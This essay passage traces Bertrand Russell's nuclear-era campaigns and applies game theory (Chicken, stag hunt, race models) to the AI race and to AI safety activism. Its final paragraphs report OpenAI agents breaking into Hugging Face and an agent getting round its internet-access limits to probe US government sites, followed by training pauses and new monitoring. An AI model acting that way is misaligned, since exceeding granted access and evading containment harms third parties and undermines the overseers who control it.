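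Ronald Clark, one of his biographers, concluded that Russell was trying to hide a warlike period. Blitz thinks that Russell, exasperated by years of hostile questions, stopped insisting on the difference between threatening and attacking, and then became confused about what he had said and when. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter, which could have damaged him as a leader of the peace movement. It is hard to believe that he simply forgot, because he had described the policy in print in 1951 and cited that description in 1953. Perkins's explanation fits the record best, though the record can't prove Russell's motive.

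Russell was more candid on BBC television in March 1959. The interviewer, John Freeman, asked whether it was true that he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell said. He then qualified this by saying that he had not advocated a nuclear war, but had wanted great pressure on Russia to accept the Baruch Plan, and had thought war might be necessary if Russia kept refusing. He had believed that the Russians would probably give way. Freeman asked whether, if they hadn't, he would have been prepared to face the consequences and use the weapons on them. Russell said that he would. He added that the bombs of that time were not nearly as bad as modern ones, and that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

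## From threats to public warning: manifesto, conferences and civil disobedience

Russell's case for an ultimatum depended on any war being fought while only the West had atomic bombs. By 1954 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, so a war to impose international control would have been about as destructive as the war he wanted to prevent. He had also stopped expecting Moscow to give in to a threat. He still wanted a world government with a monopoly on the major weapons, but he now had to persuade both sides to accept one.

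His politics changed more slowly than this reasoning suggests. Andrew Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, shows that in September 1954 Russell was still warning against both appeasement and any slowing of rearmament. He also wrote for a series of anti-Communist booklets that the British Foreign Office subsidised. Russell later said that Stalin's death in 1953 and the Bravo test in 1954 had changed his outlook, but Bone thinks that Russell's growing hostility to the United States mattered more than any warmer feeling towards the Soviet Union. As late as the end of 1955, Russell wrote in an unpublished typescript that the world owed its peace to nuclear weapons on both sides. Ten years earlier, in the Lords, he had passed over the similar possibility that fear of the bomb might prevent a great war.

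### "Man's Peril"

The BBC nearly turned Russell's best-known broadcast into a light discussion programme. In November 1954 a producer told him that a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister would also speak after him, so that listeners could hear from three generations. Russell answered that he had planned "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind" and that she would easily find some other old man to take his place. The BBC gave way, and he spoke alone on 23 December, straight after the nine o'clock news, to between six and seven million people.

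Russell's *Man's Peril* (1954) argues that neither side could win a war with hydrogen bombs, because fallout could spread far beyond the targets. An agreement to ban the bombs would not help, since both sides would start making them again once war broke out. Governments therefore have to give up war itself, but neither side can say so first, because a government that promised never to fight would be at the other's mercy. Russell compares them to two duellists who both want to call off the duel but fear being thought cowards. Only friends of both men can rescue them, by suggesting terms that they accept at the same moment.

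Russell wanted neutral countries to act as these friends. They would appoint a commission of experts to report on what a hydrogen-bomb war would do to the combatants and to everyone else, then invite all the great powers to say whether they agreed. He had India in mind and named it in a draft. He met Prime Minister Nehru in February 1955, but by the end of March the Indian government had backed away.

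The proposal sensibly addressed the fear of looking weak, which was one obstacle. It did less about the problem that two governments can agree a war would ruin them both and still threaten each other with it.

Russell also used his expert witnesses selectively. He quoted two retired air marshals, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, to show that another world war would be suicidal. The editors of his papers point out that both men also thought the hydrogen bomb might keep the peace, which Russell did not tell his listeners. Slessor had called the weapons "a reason for real hope" on a television programme in which Russell took part.

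### The Manifesto and its signatories

The broadcast brought Russell a great many letters. One came from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist who led the pro-Soviet World Peace Council. He wanted an international conference of scientists to issue a warning. Russell preferred a short declaration by a few eminent people of differing politics. Albert Einstein agreed, and suggested including "politically tinged people like Joliot" if people from the other side offset them.

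Russell cut and revised his radio broadcast "Man's Peril" to make the declaration, and he toned down its claims. In the broadcast he had said that a bomb could now be 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He lowered this to 2,500 in the declaration, which matches a published estimate by the physicist Ralph Lapp of the size beyond which bigger bombs gained little. He also changed his statement that a war was "quite likely" to end the human race to say that it "might quite possibly" do so. The broadcast had closed by offering mankind a choice between paradise and universal death, and in the declaration he changed the second option to the risk of universal death.

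*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), available in full from Pugwash, urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. It also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. It did not call for an end to nuclear tests, though Kraft and Sachse (2020) say in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that it did. It said an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would be welcome, "though only as a first step". Russell doubted that such an agreement would have even that much value, but added the passage to conciliate Communist opinion. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, signed only after Russell let him add a footnote requiring balanced cuts in all armaments. Joliot-Curie also added footnotes, including one specifying that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences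 between States", which presumably did not rule out revolutions.

Einstein died on 18 April 1955, while Russell was flying from Rome to Paris. When the captain announced the news, Russell feared that the project was finished, but he found a letter with Einstein's signature waiting at his hotel. Nobody could now change the substance of the text without losing Einstein's name, although Joliot-Curie kept trying until the eve of publication. Russell read out the Manifesto in London on 9 July. The physicist Joseph Rotblat chaired the event because Russell was worried about technical questions and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

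Russell only partly achieved the balance he wanted. Of the eleven signatories, only Leopold Infeld, from Poland, lived in a Communist country. Russell had invited scientists from the Soviet Union, China and India, but none of them signed. Others refused because some of the signatories were Communists. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he did not object to Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, also refused. Six days after Russell's press conference, Hahn and Max Born issued a similar warning with eighteen sponsors, all oriented towards the West. Russell welcomed it but regretted that no Communist had signed, since he and Einstein had wanted to show that scientists could agree across the political divide.

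### Pugwash

Arranging the conference took two more years. Russell had planned to hold it in New Delhi, but called it off after the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, then paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to meet in July 1957 at his house in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Russell was not well enough to travel and sent a recorded message.

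Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalls that the organisers thought the meeting more likely than not to break up in disagreement, but it did not. The scientists made most progress on the harm from radiation, the question closest to their own work. Western and Soviet participants seemed at first to disagree about it, but soon found they had only approached the problem differently, and they agreed on a report. Their only agreement on controlling nuclear weapons was about what to discuss later.

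Politics still affected the meeting. A Soviet interpreter added propaganda to a speech he was translating, until Eugene Rabinowitch, an American participant who had grown up in St Petersburg, corrected the translation. Kraft and Sachse conclude that participants never managed to set aside their national loyalties. They regard the belief that scientists could do so as a useful myth, because it gave people a reason to attend.

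In December 1957 the organisers had to decide what kind of meetings to hold next. Russell wanted large conferences that would address resolutions to the whole world. Szilard, who had once tried to keep fission research secret, wanted small ones directed at governments. The committee narrowly voted for small, private meetings, and Russell later agreed that this was wise. Participants could try out half-formed ideas without reporters present, then pass the better ones to officials they knew. But private meetings did nothing to stir up public opinion, so Russell looked for other ways to do that.

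### The campaign against the British bomb

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew out of a New Statesman article in which J. B. Priestley called on Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. It held its first public meeting in London on 17 February 1958, with Russell as president. Rotblat sat on its executive for about a month, then resigned after he and Russell agreed to divide the work. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalled that Russell would press Britain to disarm unilaterally, while he himself would work through Pugwash for agreements between countries.

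Russell's case for British disarmament depended on Britain's position as a junior nuclear power:

- The American arsenal would deter the Soviet Union whether or not Britain added to it.
- British bombs and the American bases in Britain made the country a target. Russell wrote in 1961 that the aircrews on highest alert took orders directly from Washington, so the Soviet Union might destroy Britain in reply to an order that the British government had never given.
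- If Britain claimed to need the bomb for its safety, any other country could say the same.
- A Britain outside both blocs could help to bring them together, as the duellists' friends would.

Opponents said this amounted to surrender. The American philosopher Sidney Hook argued that if the West made known that it preferred Communist rule to nuclear war, Moscow could get its way just by threatening war. Russell replied that even a dreadful tyranny can end or improve, whereas extinction is permanent. He had said in "Man's Peril" that he did not want peace through the West's "abject submission", but he would choose Communist rule if the only alternative were extinction.

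This reply explains why surrender would be better than extinction. It does not answer Hook's point that announcing this preference makes surrender more likely, and Russell himself had said much the same about governments that promise never to fight. But Hook's objection applies to the West as a whole, not to Britain alone, because the Soviet Union would still face American bombs if Britain scrapped its own. A better objection to British disarmament is that it would have left Americans to bear the risks of a deterrent that still protected Britain.

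In October 1960 the Labour Party's conference voted for unilateral disarmament. Its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had promised before the vote to "fight and fight and fight again" against the policy, and the 1961 conference reversed the decision.

### Breaking the law

Russell resigned as president of CND within weeks of the Labour vote. With the clergyman Michael Scott, he set up the Committee of 100, whose members were willing to break the law nonviolently. He explained why in the February 1961 New Statesman article that quoted Morgenstern and Snow on the likelihood of war.

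Russell was defending people who break a law in order to change government policy, as distinct from conscientious objectors, who refuse to do something they think wicked. He rejected the usual objection that citizens of a democracy can vote instead. The Allies had punished Germans for obeying atrocious orders, he argued, and he saw no logical reason why an elected government could not give such orders too. Voters also needed accurate information, and he accused ministers, their advisers and the press of withholding it. The Prime Minister had said, for example, that Washington would consult London before firing a missile from a Polaris submarine, and the American government had denied it. Newspapers were losing interest in CND's lawful marches, but they were sure to report mass law-breaking.

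The argument about publicity is modest, and events supported it for a while. On 18 February 1961 Russell, then 88, and thousands of others sat in the street outside the Ministry of Defence for nearly three hours. That September he and his wife Edith each spent seven days in prison for refusing to promise to keep the peace.

Russell also went much further, claiming that if everyone who disapproved of nuclear policy joined in, they could "compel" statesmen to change it. This would allow a determined minority to overrule a majority. He could answer that human survival justifies what a dispute over taxes would not, but then the case for breaking the law depends on how likely extinction is, and his estimates were far too high. He was also careless with facts in an article in which he accused others of misleading the public. He said that Claude Eatherly, his example of a repentant bomber, had dropped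 the bomb on Hiroshima, but Eatherly had flown the plane that checked the weather.

The Committee declined quickly. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* describes how the authorities charged six members under the Official Secrets Act after demonstrations at air bases, and a court sent them to prison in February 1962. Russell called for 7,000 people to sit down outside the Air Ministry that September, but had to cancel because too few volunteered. He resigned the following January.

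### Telegrams over Cuba

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The next day Russell sent telegrams to Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He told Kennedy that the blockade was a desperate act with no conceivable justification, and he asked Khrushchev not to let it provoke him. Khrushchev replied in a public letter that his government would make no reckless decisions and that he would consider a summit meeting. Kennedy replied that Russell might direct his attention to the burglars rather than to the people who had caught them.

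McMaster University says that Russell was "involved in mediating" the Cuban missile crisis, which overstates his role. His exchange with Khrushchev let the Soviet leader show restraint in public before conceding anything to Kennedy, and this may have helped a little. But the two governments settled the crisis through their own letters and private talks, and there is no good evidence that Russell changed either leader's decision. Kennedy also had little reason to treat him as neutral, because Russell condemned the American side and asked the Soviet side to be patient.

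### What the campaigns achieved

The best evidence that protest worked is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* that public pressure produced it. President Eisenhower's administration had no plans for nuclear arms control when it took office in 1953. In 1957, when weapons scientists urged him to continue testing, Eisenhower told them that world opinion made this very difficult and that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The next year the nuclear powers voluntarily stopped testing. After the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, President Kennedy waited eight months before testing in the atmosphere again. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that most of the credit for moving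 Kennedy towards a treaty belonged to two American protest groups and the chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the Manifesto.

Eisenhower's remark is particularly good evidence, because he made it to people who wanted him to continue testing, and he had no reason to flatter the protesters. But it shows pressure from world opinion in general, and Wiesner's list does not include Russell, CND or Pugwash. Protest also cannot explain the timing, since the British movement was already shrinking by 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* notes that the Cuban crisis gave the negotiations new impetus.

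The case for Pugwash depends more on testimony. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser at the time, said nearly thirty years later that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". His opinion carries some weight because he had taken part in the official negotiations. Spaulding (2025), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, writes that the signatories' call for new thinking strongly influenced the reforms of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, but gives no evidence. Gorbachev did praise Pugwash for helping to end the Cold War. Rotblat, who had an interest in claiming success, admitted in New Humanist's *Russell Remembered* (1972) that nobody could measure the effect of the conferences precisely.

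CND's record is worse when judged by its demands, since Britain kept its nuclear weapons. Anderson (1988), in *CND First Time Around*, a review of Richard Taylor's history of the movement, says that CND achieved none of its goals but helped to break up the political consensus of post-war Britain. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, see Russell's justification for breaking the law in Extinction Rebellion's climate protests.

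The test ban also weakened the movement that had helped to bring it about. Governments moved their tests underground, and the arms race went on. With less fallout to worry about, much of the public lost interest, while many activists were exhausted or turned to the Vietnam War. The protesters had won a reduction in fallout, the part of the problem that affected people's daily lives, but governments could grant this without giving up any weapons.

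Russell came to think that each of his methods had been partly effective at best. This seems about right, and it helps explain why he kept changing them.

### Campaigning against advanced AI

Campaigners against advanced AI have tried most of these methods in under four years. In an open letter in March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did so.

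In October 2025 the same institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Like Russell, the organisers looked for signatories who disagreed about nearly everything else. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one. The earlier warning had required little of them, but a prohibition would have stopped work that their companies were doing.

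The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together small groups of Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants recalled the scientific cooperation of the Cold War and proposed "red lines" for AI. Among other things, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. It is too early to judge the effect, and if Zuckerman was right about Pugwash, outsiders could not have seen its influence at the time either.

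A small group called Stop AI has copied the Committee of 100 by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of its members. According to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Russell had no comparable legal option because he was opposing his own government's defence policy. When that dispute reached court, his colleagues were the defendants.

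Campaigners have had more success in elections. The news site Transformer judged that groups favouring AI safety did well in the November 2026 US midterms and that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though the issue seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races, and any bill would still need President Trump's signature. Labour's 1960 vote is a reason for caution, because the unilateralists won it but the party reversed the policy within a year.

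### Experts, evidence and users

Rotblat could check the official account of the Bravo test without anyone's permission. In April 1954 he had told British television viewers, as governments then maintained, that the hydrogen bomb produced little more radioactivity than the Hiroshima bomb. A few months later a Japanese scientist gave him measurements from the contaminated fishing boat that did not fit this account. Rotblat worked out that most of the fallout must have come from the bomb's outer shell of uranium, and he published this although the British government tried to stop him. By contrast, the evidence about AI systems is mostly held by the companies. The METR investigators could read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

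Many of the people who understand AI best work for these companies or own shares in them, which makes their warnings harder to interpret. A sceptic can say that they are advertising their products' power, though an executive who calls his own product a threat to humanity also invites regulation and, since November, lawsuits. If the California case succeeds, company lawyers may well advise executives to say less. But AI researchers have power that most of Russell's signatories lacked, because their employers need them. They can refuse to build a system or insist on testing it first.

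Experts also disagree more about AI than they did about the bomb. Russell claimed in 1954 that the people who knew most were the gloomiest. This was an exaggeration even then, as the two air marshals show, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, attacked Rotblat in the Lords for saying that small doses of radiation could cause cancer. But nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the main danger exists. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called the idea that AI will take over the world ridiculous. An open letter signed by prominent people can't settle this, because there are prominent people on the other side too. Pugwash made progress on radiation because both sides had measurements to compare, but AI researchers have few equivalent measurements of whether a system would try to escape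 human control.

The public's relationship to AI also differs from its relationship to fallout. Fallout came down on people who had not asked for it and gained nothing from it, while more than a billion people now use AI, mostly by choice. They have something to lose from a prohibition, and their everyday experience of a helpful assistant may make talk of extinction sound far-fetched. In 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on public complaints about job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These complaints could bring new laws, as fallout helped to bring the test ban. But a government could deal with all three and still let companies build superintelligence, as the nuclear powers stopped most of the fallout and went on building bombs.

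## Arms races and the game of Chicken

After the test ban, the American and Soviet governments could each still cite the other's arsenal as a reason to build more bombs. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons largely in response to one another. Each side's gain makes the other feel less safe, so both can spend heavily and end up no safer. The Franck Report, written by scientists in June 1945, warned in a passage that Russell quoted that without an effective international agreement, the nuclear arms race would be "on in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of nuclear weapons.

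Other races are less dangerous. A company that falls behind in a commercial race loses sales, but it need not fear an attack by the winner, and customers usually gain from the competition. A laboratory that loses a scientific race misses the credit for a discovery but can still read about it and use it. People are racing to build advanced AI for profit, for scientific credit and for military power, so it is not obvious which kind of race AI development most resembles.

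### Brinkmanship as a game

In the 1950s the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, became known for "brinkmanship", a willingness to go to the edge of war to make the other side back down. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), Russell compared this to Chicken, which he had heard was a sport of "youthful degenerates". Two drivers speed towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line. The first to swerve earns the other's contempt, and if neither swerves, both die. Russell found it absurd that people condemned the drivers, who risked only their own lives, but admired statesmen who risked the lives of hundreds of millions of people.

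Lackey searched the main strategic books of the period and found no earlier use of the comparison. Herman Kahn, who disagreed with Russell about most things, credited him with it.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes the comparison more exact. Suppose a driver who holds firm while the other swerves gets +1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. Each cell below gives A's result, then B's.

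| | B swerves | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A holds firm | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player could improve on by changing alone. Chicken has two in which the players make definite choices: A holds firm and B swerves, or B holds firm and A swerves. Both swerving isn't an equilibrium, because either driver could have got +1 by holding firm instead. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, but if both hold firm to get it, they crash.

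There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that B holds firm. If A holds firm, A's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100), which is 1 − 101*p*. If A swerves, it is −*p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/100, so each driver holds firm 1 per cent of the time and they crash in one game out of 10,000. By the formula for repeated risk, the chance of at least one crash in a hundred such crises would be about 1 per cent.

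This is far less alarming than Russell's prediction that the drivers would crash "sooner or later". But he thought the payoffs would change, because after enough crises leaders would come to feel that "loss of face is more dreadful than nuclear annihilation". If the loss from backing down alone is 90 instead of 1, each driver holds firm about 9 per cent of the time and the chance of a crash rises to nearly 1 per cent per crisis. If the loss is more than 100, holding firm is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so they are certain to crash.

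At that point the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. Unlike Chicken, the game has only this one equilibrium.

Lackey considers the Prisoner's Dilemma the only serious rival to Chicken as a model of the Cold War. The two games probably fit different parts of it. Building weapons looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma if each government prefers to build more whatever the other does. A confrontation over Berlin or Cuba looks more like Chicken, because standing firm is the worst choice if the other side also stands firm.

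### Why seeing the folly doesn't help

Russell blamed both sides for playing Chicken. Lackey objects that a state often can't choose whether to play. If a rival has already started, a government is in the game even if it calls the game foolish.

Being sensible can even be a handicap. If A's opponent sees that A knows holding firm is foolish, the opponent can expect A to swerve and will do better by driving straight on. The economist Thomas Schelling had written in the late 1950s about threats that leave something to chance, in which a government lets a crisis become dangerous enough that nobody fully controls it. Lackey objects that such threats work when one side makes them but lead to disaster when both do. Kahn later gave the best-known example, in which a driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, unless the other driver has done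 the same.

Russell partly answered this problem in "Man's Peril", where he proposed that neutral countries persuade both sides to back down at once. But both players swerving is not an equilibrium in Chicken, so each side would still be tempted to cheat, and someone would have to monitor them. His proposal that Britain disarm unilaterally avoided this problem only because Britain was not one of the two main rivals.

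### A race in which the winner can crash

In Chicken, a driver who holds firm while the other swerves is perfectly safe. A country or company that wins a race to build advanced AI may not be, because it might lose control of the system it has built. Let *r* be the probability that the winner's system causes a disaster for everybody, and keep the payoffs from the table. Racing against a side that yields is then worth:

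(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−100) = 1 − 101*r*

If the other side holds back, holding back too has a payoff of 0, so racing is the better choice only if *r* is below 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

Informed people are on both sides of that line. The 2022 forecasting tournament did not ask about *r*, which concerns one winner of one race. But someone who used the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for *r* would race against a rival who had given up, while someone who used the AI specialists' 3 per cent would not. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about *r*, and the rest is about how much winning is worth. Someone who values victory at 10 instead of 1 would accept an *r* of up to about 9 per cent.

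Yielding looks worse if the rival is certain to race. Suppose that when both sides race they are equally likely to win, and that the winner's system causes disaster with probability *r*. Racing is then worth −100*r*. Yielding is worth −(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or −1 − 99*r*, which is lower for any *r* below 100 per cent, because the side that yields faces the same risk of disaster and also loses the race.

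When *r* is above about 1 per cent, there are two equilibria: both sides race, or both hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It is more hopeful than Chicken, because a side that sees its rival hold back has no reason to take advantage. Both prefer mutual restraint, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back. When *r* is below that level, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

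Racing may also make disaster more likely, since developers in a hurry skip tests. If a second racer raises the probability of disaster by more than about one percentage point, yielding is better even against a rival who will never stop. Few people who say "if we don't build it, they will" seem to have considered this possibility.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. Only the value they assign to losing has to change. If losing counts as −20 instead of −1, and officials assume the rival's system would be safe, they should prefer winning to losing as long as *r* is below about 21 per cent. If they think the rival's system would be just as dangerous as their own, they have even less reason to hold back alone, but a much stronger reason to seek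 an agreement.

### Races against rivals who were not there

A government in a race has to guess how far along its rival is, and governments have guessed badly. The physicists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb believed that German scientists were well on the way to one. Russell wrote that after the war British and American scientists discovered "to their complete astonishment" that the Germans had been "nowhere near success". German officials had decided in 1942 not to pursue a bomb on an industrial scale.

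Russell did not blame the physicists, and he was right not to. A Nazi victory would have been so terrible that even a small chance of a German bomb justified a large effort. It is harder to justify continuing the work after the evidence showed that there was no German bomb to race against. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned this at the end of 1944, but hardly any of his colleagues followed him. The project had acquired other purposes by then, and it continued.

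The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet bases, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, and it turned out that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev had bluffed to look strong, but his bluff helped to bring about an American build-up that left him weaker.

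*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) uses the wartime bomb project as an example of a general problem. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, which raises the risk for everyone. With better information, rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, but those who learn that they are close may drastically cut safety to win. In the paper's model, openness usually lowers the total risk, but not when a very small lead can decide the race.

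Mistakes of this kind seem at least as likely with AI. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a 2025 essay, gives several reasons: some research is secret, new methods keep reducing the amount of compute developers need, and no state knows what its rivals have stolen. It adds that a side that wrongly believes it is losing may take extreme steps, possibly including nuclear ones. An AI company also has Khrushchev's motive to exaggerate, because investors and customers like a leader, and foreign governments may hear its boasts too.

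### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a simple 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which each developer can gain speed by taking fewer precautions and the fastest wins. Every developer is tempted to cut safety, and each cut encourages the others to do the same.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, built a more detailed model with less obvious results. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage under these rules:

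- Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every round it has some chance of moving up a level.
- In every round it either waits or deploys the technology. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better.
- The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.
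- The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster costs both of them 1. The number *e*, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity, lies between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as disaster.

Progress in safety can make this race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster each time a state deploys it, it can be in both states' interest to wait, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. If researchers cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, the total chance of disaster in this example rises from roughly 4 to roughly 17 per cent, even if the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

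This is risk compensation, the tendency of people to behave less carefully when an activity becomes safer. The danger comes from a partial advance in safety that persuades cautious rivals to take more risks. Safety research can still help. Once both states are deploying everything they have, any further improvement lowers the total risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety advances are more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would have taken the gamble anyway.

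OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in 2026 somewhat resembles this. The company slowed the model's release in August because of its hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and described the stronger safeguards that would allow a release. OpenAI launched the model that month. The safeguards made each use of Astra safer, but they also allowed many more people to use it. Whether the total risk went up or down depends on how good the safeguards are, which outsiders can't easily judge.

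Stafford and colleagues' other main finding is that a close race is safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology. They compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner, while runners who are level can hope to win honestly and those who are hopelessly behind give up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to gamble, the close race is more dangerous. Hatz's description of the model as showing the particular dangers of closely matched competitors covers only this second case.

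*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea of a reckless laggard. Participants played a game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players risked nothing like a real catastrophe, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

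Models of this kind also leave out a great deal. In this one, states know the exact probability of disaster, which AI developers do not, and they eventually reach a level of knowledge at which the danger disappears. Stafford and colleagues tested a version without that safe level and got largely similar results. Their firmest conclusion is that enmity increases the risk wherever it affects it.

### Whether AI competition is an arms race

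Most scholars in Hatz's survey do not think AI competition as a whole is an arms race. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, and a country that uses it to improve its hospitals does not make its neighbours less safe. They prefer the term "technology race". Some compare the competition to the race to the moon, in which prestige mattered more than any military use of the moon.

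They make an exception for military AI, where there is a growing arms race. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukraine produces and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and increasingly relies on AI to find targets. Manufacturers improve their designs every few weeks as each side adapts to the other. He expects superpowers to need investments on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes.

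The military AI race is also hard to separate from the commercial one. Ferguson points out that the ingredients of AI weapons include ordinary computer chips and freely available AI models. A data centre contains nothing like bomb-grade uranium that would reveal a military purpose. So the fact that AI has many uses doesn't make the competition harmless. A government may fear a rival's civilian AI industry because the rival's army could use it.

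Calling AI development an arms race also has political effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises what it calls the Regulation Sacrifice argument, which holds that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The argument assumes that a lead would last, that regulation would slow the leader down, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. Vice President Vance has used a version of it, as has Google in a submission to the American government. Companies that want fewer rules benefit when people think of AI as an arms race. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but governments might still use advanced AI against each other.

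The biggest difference between this race and the nuclear one is the role of private firms. In the Cold War, companies built bombers and missiles because governments ordered them. The leading AI companies decide for themselves what to build, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other at least as directly as with anyone in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is much harder across national borders. The American companies are all subject to one government, as Washington and Moscow were not, so a rule that slowed them all equally would leave none of them behind the others. That rule would not end the race with China, so the race between companies and the race between countries need different remedies.

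### Stopping alone

In February 2026 the AI researcher Stuart Russell said he believed the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would immediately remove its head (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

Anthropic seemed to agree. It had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise that same month. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic based its argument on what would happen if only one developer paused.

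Over the next eight months OpenAI repeatedly stopped work on its own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

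In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

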